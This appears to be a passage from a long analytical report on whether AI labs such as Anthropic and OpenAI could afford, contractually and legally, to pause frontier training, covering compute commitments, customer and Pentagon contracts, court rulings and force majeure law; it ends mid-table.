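Preferred stock usually converts into common stock when a company goes public. Its protective provisions, redemption right, liquidation preference and special board seats then end. Investors normally also lose their contractual rights to receive private information and to buy part of each new share issue. They often keep registration rights, which let them ask the company to file the paperwork needed to sell their shares to the public.

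According to Anthropic's prospectus, the cloud companies' Class N shares generally become voting Class A stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon could therefore sell shares to someone who would vote against a pause, but those votes would carry little weight against the founders' and the trust's.

Listing on a stock exchange doesn't necessarily end a lab's separate funding contracts. Amazon's agreement with OpenAI, for example, entitled Amazon to common stock if it paid after OpenAI listed. A listed lab could therefore still lose a tranche of funding by pausing.

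SoftBank's and Amazon's preferred shares in OpenAI will convert when the company goes public, so any protective provisions attached to them should end then. If a long pause delayed the listing, those investors would keep their preferred rights at a time when OpenAI might need their consent to raise more money.

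## Must a lab keep paying for compute it stops using?

A lab usually must keep paying, because most large compute contracts require payment for capacity whether or not the lab uses it. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It could probably still afford to stop training for a year, since only about a tenth of this is due in 2027 and it would keep earning revenue from its existing models.

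### How the contracts work

A supplier pays for land, power and chips long before a lab uses them, so it wants the lab to promise payment beforehand. The lab reserves capacity for several years, and the supplier delivers it in blocks as it finishes building. The lab normally starts paying for each block on delivery, so late delivery also delays payment.

A minimum-spending clause commits the lab to spend at least a set sum over the contract's term. If the lab promises $10 billion over five years and buys only $7 billion of services, it must pay the remaining $3 billion, called a true-up. A take-or-pay clause is stricter because the lab pays for reserved capacity in every period, even if the machines are idle. A lab with a minimum-spending clause might be able to buy very little during a one-year pause and catch up afterwards, unless the contract also sets yearly minimums.

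Some suppliers want part of the money in advance. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors before it went public in 2025 that customers with long contracts typically prepaid 15% to 25% of the contract's value. A lab that pauses has little chance of getting a prepayment back.

Some contracts let either side leave for any reason after giving notice. Others let the customer leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, so a lab couldn't leave just because it wanted to pause.

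Lenders often finance the supplier. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom absorbs the losses. An earlier financing vehicle of this kind has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

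These lenders need the lab to keep paying rent whether or not it uses the chips. In some equipment leases, American commercial law makes the customer's promise to pay irrevocable once the customer accepts the equipment. A supplier that wants to help a paused lab may also need its lenders' consent to reduce the rent.

### Firm promises and headline totals

Many of the largest sums reported in the news were never debts. In 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. By early 2026 the plan had become a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). An "up to" figure is only a maximum, so the final amount can be lower. A letter of intent also normally records a plan without obliging either side to complete it, so a lab can usually drop one without owing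 anything.

Anthropic's listing documents make it possible to separate some of its firm promises from the rest. The terms in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

| Anthropic's supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
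|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To mid-2033 | If Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it; Anthropic can also cancel blocks Microsoft hasn't delivered |
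| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Partners who will run data centers for Anthropic | $125.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases | Not clear from public reports |
| Google and others, for later capacity using Google's chips | Estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not clear from public reports |

Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion is out of date. It relied on an October filing that left the official total blank. An amendment on 2 November gave the total as $895.4 billion, as Rijo reported, and another on 10 November gave $900.9 billion. The $900.9 billion excludes the later capacity in the last row, which would take the total past $1 trillion. Mowshowitz's figure of $131 billion in hand matches the filings.

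OpenAI's debts are harder to establish, because it has published no such filing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the investment site AIStockWire, counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts in November. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion from the site's figure for Amazon leaves $138 billion for OpenAI, and most of the rest appears to be with CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot calculate what it would owe after a pause.

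OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times, but a lower forecast doesn't release it from a contract it has signed. Sam Altman spoke of spending about $1.4 trillion in late 2025. The company gave investors a figure of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). These figures may cover different periods, and the changes don't show that Oracle or Microsoft has forgiven a payment.

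### Leaving the SpaceX contract

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029, according to a May 2026 SpaceX filing reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies then enlarged the deal, which raised the price. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026.

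Anthropic and SpaceX now have at least two compute agreements, which neither company can cancel during initial periods ending in January and March 2027. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May. If the initial periods run to the last day of each month, those dates would be about a month later. Ninety days at the full rate for both agreements would cost roughly $9.3 billion.

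In June SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that either side could use the exit "without adverse contractual consequences". Elon Musk had written a few days earlier that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. The exit helps a lab that wants to pause, but it also lets SpaceX take the machines back while the lab still wants to use them.

Anthropic's most expensive compute may be the easiest to give up because it is short-term. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. SpaceX received about the same amount that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sums may be largely the same payments, although TechCrunch linked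 the short-term spending to smaller cloud companies.

### A twelve-month training pause in cash

Suppose Anthropic stops all frontier training for the whole of 2027 but keeps selling its existing models. The estimate below depends on these assumptions:

- **Opening cash:** Anthropic starts with $249 billion. This is the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments it held on 30 September plus the proceeds of its November share sale, with no other change in the last quarter of 2026.
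- **Compute bill:** It pays $82 billion in 2027. The November filing puts $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and about $381 billion in the following 39 months, an average of $117 billion a year. Nine months at the lower rate and three at the higher rate come to $82 billion.
- **Other costs:** These stay at the third-quarter rate of about $18 billion a year, leaving out compute, pay in shares and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.
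- **Customers' share of compute:** Serving customers takes 27% of the bill. It cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, out of a total compute cost of about $9 billion.
- **Training's share:** Two-thirds of the remaining compute would have gone to frontier training. The other third supports safety research and smaller experiments, which continue.
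- **Everything else:** Suppliers deliver on time. Anthropic pays no tax or interest, signs no new contracts, and raises no new money.

| Use of compute | Bill for 2027 | During the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $22 billion | Continues and earns revenue |
| Safety research and smaller experiments | $20 billion | Continues but earns nothing directly |
| Frontier training | $40 billion | Stops, but Anthropic still owes the money |

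Anthropic could reduce the $40 billion by ending its two agreements with SpaceX. If both end by 30 June, it avoids six months of payments at $3.1 billion a month, or about $19 billion. This assumes the filing's totals include SpaceX payments beyond the notice period. If they don't, the $82 billion already excludes those payments.

That would leave about $21 billion of unused capacity from other suppliers. If those suppliers let Anthropic resell half of it at half price, Anthropic would recover about $5 billion. It could also defer $5 billion of rent by using its Broadcom notes, which would add $450 million in interest over a year. These steps together would save about $29 billion of cash in 2027.

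The result depends much more on revenue. The last column assumes that the pause continues beyond 2027, revenue stays the same, and Anthropic makes none of these savings.

| Revenue in 2027 | Cash used without savings | Cash left at year end | Cash left with savings | Money lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion, the third-quarter rate | $33 billion | $216 billion | $245 billion | Beyond 2030, narrowly |
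| $34 billion, half that rate | $67 billion | $182 billion | $211 billion | Late 2029 |
| Nothing, because Anthropic also withdraws its models | $101 billion | $148 billion | $177 billion | Early 2029 |

Anthropic could therefore pay its bills through a one-year training pause even if its revenue halved. It could have done so without the share sale, which accounts for $117 billion of the cash in every row. But in this example, a pause in 2029 would use about twice as much cash as one in 2027 at the same revenue, because the average compute bill rises to $117 billion a year from October 2027.

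Anthropic would owe nearly all of this compute money even if it never paused. A pause would take away the revenue growth Anthropic was relying on to pay the larger bills in later years, so the financial damage might appear mainly after training had restarted.

### Why a voluntary pause is no excuse

Contract law can excuse a party from performing because of an outside event, and many contracts have a "force majeure" clause that lists such events, including wars, earthquakes and government orders. A lab's own decision to stop training isn't an outside event, and these clauses often don't excuse payment even when a listed event occurs.

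American courts interpret force majeure clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), tenants who ran a roller-skating rink couldn't renew the liability insurance their lease required. New York's highest court refused to excuse them, because the clause in their lease didn't specifically cover the loss of insurance and they could have anticipated the problem. A lab that had published a policy on when it would pause would struggle to argue that it hadn't foreseen a pause.

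Two other doctrines, impracticability and frustration of purpose, generally wouldn't excuse a lab that chose to pause. Impracticability can excuse a party if an unexpected event makes performance extremely difficult. Frustration of purpose applies if an event destroys the main reason for the contract. Both generally require that the party didn't cause the event, and here the lab did. Paying for unused chips is also unpleasant but still possible, and the contract keeps much of its purpose if the same chips can serve customers.

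### What the supplier can claim

If the lab leaves the contract in force but doesn't use its capacity, the supplier can demand the agreed price. In *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern* (1987), a dispute over natural gas, a federal appeals court held that a buyer could perform a take-or-pay contract either by taking the gas or by paying for gas it didn't take. On that reasoning, the payment isn't compensation for a breach, so the lab can't reduce it by arguing that the supplier should have found another customer. To lower its cost, the lab would need the supplier's agreement or a contractual right to sublet the machines.

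If the lab announces that it won't pay for the rest of the term, the supplier can end the contract and claim damages. Its claim is reduced by what it saves or could reasonably earn elsewhere, a rule lawyers call the duty to mitigate.

Suppose a lab abandons a compute contract with $20 billion still to pay over four years. The supplier leaves the machines idle for six months, saving $500 million on electricity and other running costs, then rents them out at 80% of the old price. Over the remaining three and a half years it receives $14 billion, so its claim against the lab falls to $5.5 billion. If a glut of chips means it can get only 40% of the old price, it receives $7 billion and can claim $12.5 billion. A court would normally reduce these sums a little because the supplier gets the money before it was due.

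A new customer doesn't always reduce the supplier's claim against the lab. If the supplier had enough spare machines to serve both, it could argue that it would have earned income from both anyway. This argument is weak during a shortage, when a supplier can serve someone new only by using the capacity the lab gave up.

SpaceX's statements would help a customer argue for a large reduction. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was so scarce. SpaceX had a reason to sound confident, since it was trying to show that it didn't depend on the contract. But it does have another large customer in Google, which pays it $920 million a month and, according to Musk, wants more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, so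 SpaceX could lose both customers if the shortage ended.

Suppliers can act faster than by suing, because cloud contracts commonly let them suspend service to a customer who doesn't pay. A lab that withheld payment for its training machines could also lose the machines that serve its customers, and with them the income it needed to survive the pause. When its $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic mature, Amazon can also recover money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

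A supplier may still prefer to negotiate, because a bankrupt customer pays very little. This matters most to suppliers that depend heavily on one contract. The British cloud company Nscale has a commitment from a lab worth 3,133 times Nscale's annual revenue (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*). Oracle, whose credit rating fell in July 2026, is also heavily exposed to OpenAI (Bawa, 2026, *Microsoft's OpenAI exposure matches Oracle's. Only Oracle got downgraded*). In November, after raising $20 billion, Oracle insisted that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle might agree to delay some deliveries, but it would find it hard to give up the payments because it borrowed to build the capacity.

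Large cloud companies can wait longer. In September, Amazon reported about $578 billion of signed future cloud business, and Anthropic's minimum is less than a fifth of that. EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) reports that Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler saw little near-term contract risk for the large providers but thought companies that specialize in compute could suffer more if the shortage eased.

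### Could existing models fill the idle machines?

The strongest evidence that compute commitments make a pause unaffordable is that the labs have secured so little future income. Kahn pointed out that Anthropic's customers can often reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, just over 1% of what it has since promised to pay. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A long pause would make that much harder if rivals kept releasing better models.

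Most chips used for training can also run finished models. Anthropic already has software that moves its work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini. There is also evidence of unmet demand. OpenAI, for example, stopped accepting new ChatGPT Pro subscriptions in September. A lab in that position could sell some of the compute freed by a training pause, or use it to replace expensive short-term compute.

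But Anthropic's customers would need to use nearly three times as much compute to fill the freed capacity. In the 2027 example, serving customers takes $22 billion of compute, and stopping training frees another $40 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and at that rate usage could nearly triple in about eight months. However, new models probably drove much of that growth, and a training pause would stop more from arriving. Anthropic could cut prices to attract more use, but it would then earn less from each machine.

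So the reply is convincing for a pause of a few months at a lab whose models are still among the best. For a pause of several years, it depends on customers still choosing old models, and cash reserves matter more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That gives it some room for a pause, unless the pause coincides with a fall in demand across the industry.

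A board that wants the option to pause has to negotiate for it before signing a compute contract. It could ask for the right to sublet machines, postpone deliveries or end the contract on notice. The SpaceX agreements show that a lab can get an exit clause even in a very large contract, but flexible capacity is expensive. Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter mainly to short-term compute and the charge for matching donations.

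## Do customer and government contracts oblige a lab to carry on?

Customer and government contracts mostly don't oblige a lab to carry on. Customers generally pay for access to existing models, so a lab can stop training new ones without breaching its contracts. Its standard terms usually let it withdraw a model too, if it gives notice. Microsoft has much broader rights to OpenAI's technology, but nothing the two companies have published obliges OpenAI to produce a new model. A government has more power than either Microsoft or ordinary customers because it can punish a supplier in ways that no ordinary customer can, as Anthropic found in 2026 when it refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

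### What ordinary customers can claim

The standard business terms described here were in force in late 2025. Labs can revise them, and large customers often negotiate their own.

Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend service if it reasonably sees a risk to the service, or if supplying the customer becomes illegal or materially more expensive. It can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It also promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Google Cloud promises 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, unless it offers a similar replacement or there is a material security risk. OpenAI announces model shutdown dates in advance and can suspend access for security reasons.

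An overnight withdrawal is the hardest kind to fit within these terms. If criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, a clause about risks to the lab's own service may not cover the danger to the hospitals. A lab that can wait 30 days before withdrawing a model faces much less contractual risk.

Uptime promises add little to a lab's obligation to carry on. OpenAI has offered 99.9% uptime on a premium plan, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. When Google Cloud misses a target like this, it typically credits the customer 10% to 50% of that service's monthly bill, and the credit is the customer's only remedy for the missed target.

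Suppose a software company pays a lab $12 million a year for a model and builds its own products on it. The lab withdraws the model overnight, and the company loses $15 million in profits before it can switch to a rival model. Standard terms exclude lost profits and cap most other claims at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. The company might recover prepaid fees and the extra cost of a replacement, but normally no more than $12 million in total. If the lab had first ended the contract on 30 days' notice, as Anthropic's terms allow, withdrawing the model would not have been a breach.

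The liability cap should still apply when a lab deliberately breaks a contract by withdrawing its service for honest safety reasons. California law governs many of these contracts, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's supreme court held that companies can't limit their liability for willfully injuring someone, but can limit it for a breach of contract that violates no separate legal duty.

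Even without suing, customers can make it hard for a lab to withdraw a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it to paying subscribers within days because so many people complained.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after OpenAI achieves AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft also received rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's license to the models and products non-exclusive but kept the 2032 date.

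Microsoft has rights to use what OpenAI makes. The companies' announcements include no delivery schedule or minimum number of models, although the full contract is confidential. If OpenAI stopped training for a year, Microsoft could keep selling the models it already had.

A release pause could cause more conflict with Microsoft. Under the October 2025 announcement, the research Microsoft could access included models intended only for internal use. Microsoft might therefore ask for a finished model that OpenAI had withheld from the public. OpenAI could reply that its Safety and Security Committee had halted the model, but outsiders can't tell whether such an order would limit Microsoft's rights.

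Microsoft could also keep developing AI while OpenAI paused. The 2025 terms allow it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and to use OpenAI's technology to do this, subject to limits on computing power. A pause might therefore delay OpenAI's next model without doing much to slow work on similar ones.

If OpenAI produced no new model, Microsoft's best argument would be that OpenAI had an implied duty to keep producing them. *Feld v. Henry S. Levy & Sons* (1975) gives that argument some support. A bakery had agreed to sell Feld all the bread crumbs it produced, then dismantled its crumb oven because the crumbs weren't profitable enough. New York's highest court held that good faith required the bakery to continue until it could properly cancel the contract, unless continuing would cause it more than trivial losses. But a bakery that stopped because its oven was dangerous would have had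 a much better defense, and so would a lab that stopped because its models were dangerous. *Feld* also concerned a sale of goods, and a court might not apply it to a technology license.

Microsoft would then have to prove what it had lost. In *Kenford v. County of Erie* (1986), a company had expected to manage a domed stadium that the county never built. The same New York court refused to award the company 20 years of lost profits, which it considered too speculative. Profits from a model that nobody has trained would be at least as hard to estimate.

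OpenAI also owes Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. A pause that reduced OpenAI's revenue would reduce these payments, but that wouldn't be a breach unless the contract set a minimum.

Apple's agreement with Google comes closer to a promise of future technology. The companies announced in January 2026 that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. They said the agreement would last several years, but didn't publish delivery dates or penalties.

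If a lab withdraws a product, a partner may simply leave, as Disney did with OpenAI. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and to invest $1 billion in the company. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to close Sora, and Disney dropped the investment. OpenAI acted for business reasons, but withdrawing a product for safety reasons could also cost a lab a partner's money.

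### Government contracts

American federal agencies can normally end a contract whenever they judge that this is in the government's interest, but suppliers have no equivalent right. In a termination for convenience, as this is called, the agency pays for work already done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected from the remaining work.

If the supplier fails to perform, the agency can terminate for default, buy a replacement and charge the supplier the extra cost. For example, if a lab abandons a contract with $100 million of work remaining and a rival charges $130 million for it, the lab could owe $30 million. Standard clauses excuse only failures that are beyond the supplier's control and not its fault, so they wouldn't cover a voluntary pause. The default also goes on the supplier's record, where other agencies will see it when they award contracts.

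Federal contracts usually require the supplier to keep working during a dispute, so a lab that withdrew a model from a government customer and argued about it afterwards would already be in breach. As with private customers, though, pausing training doesn't breach a contract unless the contract calls for new models or updates. Some defense projects use specially negotiated agreements that don't include these standard clauses.

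### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defense orders ahead of other work. An agency places a "rated order", and the company must generally accept it and deliver on time even if other customers have to wait. If this makes the company break another contract, the Act protects it from paying damages. Willfully refusing a valid order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods, so an order is valid only if the relevant powers are in force.

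The government could most easily use the Act to stop a lab from withdrawing a model it already sells to the military. An order to keep supplying the model would resemble an ordinary priority order for steel or vaccines.

Ordering a lab to resume training would be harder. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that it sells access to models, not training runs. That argument would be weaker for a lab that builds special models for national security agencies, as Anthropic does. The government would also need the lab's engineers to do the training, and the Act doesn't stop them from resigning.

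The rule about regular terms of sale raises the question of whether the government could order a model while rejecting the lab's restrictions on its use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to do that to Anthropic in February 2026, but he used a different measure against the company.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

This dispute was about what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) and wasn't trying to pause anything.

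Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these events and those that followed in February and March.

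On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the Department would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though some agencies had six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

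Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress assigned challenges under one of those laws to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The results conflict only in part.

| Government action | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Northern District of California | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic | Northern District of California | Blocked |
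| Designation under section 3252, a 2010 defense procurement law | Northern District of California | Set aside on 27 August 2026 |
| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld on 25 September 2026 by two votes to one |

#### The August ruling

Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also found that nothing in the law authorized Hegseth to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

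Lin thought the government's behavior undermined its case. A day after the formal designation, the official who had written its justification emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model. But she left the Department free to choose another supplier and end its contracts lawfully.

#### The September ruling

The D.C. Circuit was applying a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. It required no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had shown that it had no remote off switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training.

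The majority also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a supplier that openly enforced limits on how customers used its product.

Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* noted that the Department had used this law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement procedures. Ending Anthropic's own contracts wouldn't have stopped other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. As MeriTalk explained in April, the exclusion bars that use, though those contractors can still use Claude elsewhere and other agencies can still work with Anthropic.

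On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

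### What this means for a lab that wants to pause

The government can cost a lab far more than the disputed contract is worth. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the government's measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Court injunctions later limited the damage, but a smaller lab might have given in before winning one.

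It's uncertain whether the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would extend to a pause. Stopping training doesn't tamper with anything the Pentagon already has. Lin found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, so those copies would keep working. A lab could therefore argue that the 2018 law covers manipulating a product, not deciding to stop making new ones.

Some of the majority's language would help the government respond. The judges wrote that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", which suggests they saw regular updates as a military necessity. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a passage in which they also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A government that disliked a long training pause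 could claim that the lab had become an unreliable supplier. It would have a stronger case against a lab that withdrew its models without warning or built safety shutdowns into them.

The risk of punishment alone may influence a board. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warned that the ruling had increased uncertainty for contractors. Anthropic similarly argued in its petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

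Government pressure has limits, however. Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its restrictions or train a model for the military, and exclusion only puts pressure on a lab that wants to keep selling. Agencies also kept seeking Mythos after the designation, so a lab has some bargaining power if the government badly wants its model.

A lab planning a withdrawal could reduce the risk by offering government users time to switch. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin cited that offer, and the respectful tone of the private negotiations, as a sign that the government was punishing the company for its public statements. Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic wasn't helpful during the phase-out. Cutting off military users overnight would provoke a much harsher response than a pause that left their existing models running.

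The dispute could also change what private customers ask for. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic had warned investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. If those protections included guaranteed access for a fixed period, Anthropic could no longer withdraw a model from those customers on 30 days' notice.

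## Would a law or government order protect a lab that pauses?

A legal duty to pause would give a lab's directors a nearly complete defense against stockholder lawsuits. It would also excuse some broken promises to customers, but it would rarely relieve the lab of its compute bills. However, no U.S. federal or state AI law in force in December 2026 lets a regulator order a lab to stop training. California requires large labs to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a lab can create a legal duty to pause by promising in its framework to do so. OpenAI left its clearest promise to stop development out of the framework it wrote for that law.

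### Stockholders can't demand lawbreaking

Delaware lets people form corporations only for lawful purposes, so directors can't knowingly break the law even if it would make money. The judge Leo Strine wrote in a 2011 case about Massey Energy's directors that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A knowing violation counts as disloyalty or bad faith, which an exculpation clause doesn't cover.

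This is true even when the penalty is trivial. Suppose a statute requires a six-month training halt that will cost a lab $3 billion, and the maximum fine for ignoring it is $1 million. Stockholders would be far better off if the lab kept training and paid the fine, but directors who chose that would be knowingly breaking the law. A stockholder who sued them for halting would be faulting them for obeying the law. Even the directors of Meta or Alphabet could therefore comply while recording that the halt would cost $3 billion and bring the company nothing.

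The defense covers statutes, regulations and official orders. It doesn't cover contracts, because directors can lawfully decide that the company is better off breaking a contract and paying damages. The legal duty also has to be clear. If the lab's lawyers disagree about whether a rule requires a halt, directors who choose the cautious reading are exercising judgment and have to rely on the business judgment rule.

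### When a government order excuses a broken contract

A typical force majeure clause might read:

> Neither party is liable for a failure or delay caused by events beyond its reasonable control, including war, natural disaster, and any law or order of a government. This clause does not excuse an obligation to pay money.

If a regulator barred a lab from releasing a model it had promised to a customer, the lab could rely on the first sentence. The second sentence would stop the lab from using the same order to avoid paying for compute.

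Without such a clause, the lab would have to rely on general contract law. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, applies to sales of goods. It excuses a seller when complying in good faith with a government order makes delivery impracticable, even if the order "later proves to be invalid". The seller must promptly notify its buyers and fairly divide whatever it can still supply among them.

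Access to an AI model is usually a service, so a court would probably apply similar rules from the common law. Section 264 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of those rules, treats a government order as an event that both sides assumed wouldn't happen when they signed. To be excused, a lab must still show that the order made performance impracticable, that the lab wasn't at fault, and that it hadn't accepted the risk.

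Informal government pressure can sometimes excuse a company's delay in fulfilling a contract. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because officials had pressed it to put military production first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but in 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict and held that complying with informal government priorities could excuse the delay. A lab that paused at the White House's request might make the same argument. OpenAI couldn't have made it when it slowed Astra's release in August, because the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, as a White House official told Axios.

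#### Orders a lab brings on itself

A company generally can't use an event it caused as an excuse for not performing a contract. In *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a Canadian fishing company needed government licenses for five trawlers and received only three. It left a trawler it had chartered without a license, then refused to keep paying for it. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, held that the company still owed the money because it had chosen which boats would go without a license. American courts reach similar results by requiring that the party asking to be excused wasn't at fault.

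A government order may protect a lab less if the lab helped bring it about. A customer might argue that a regulator ordered the halt only because the lab had let its models hack other companies. A lab that asked a regulator for an order against itself, or agreed to one in a settlement, would also struggle to argue that the order was beyond its control. Supporting a general law is less risky, since the legislature makes the final decision and the law applies to the lab's competitors too.

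#### Why the compute bill usually survives

An order to stop training doesn't prevent a lab from making its take-or-pay payments, or from using many of the machines to serve customers.

Unusual contract wording can change this. In *Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), the governor's pandemic order barred an Illinois restaurant from serving diners indoors. Its lease excused obligations hindered by government orders and didn't generally exclude rent. A bankruptcy court reduced the rent by 75% because the restaurant could still use about a quarter of the space to prepare takeout. A lab with a similar clause could offer to pay only for the chips it could still use, but suppliers that borrowed to buy those chips are unlikely to agree to such a clause.

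### What the current laws can do

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Can officials order a halt? | Must a lab follow its own safety framework? |
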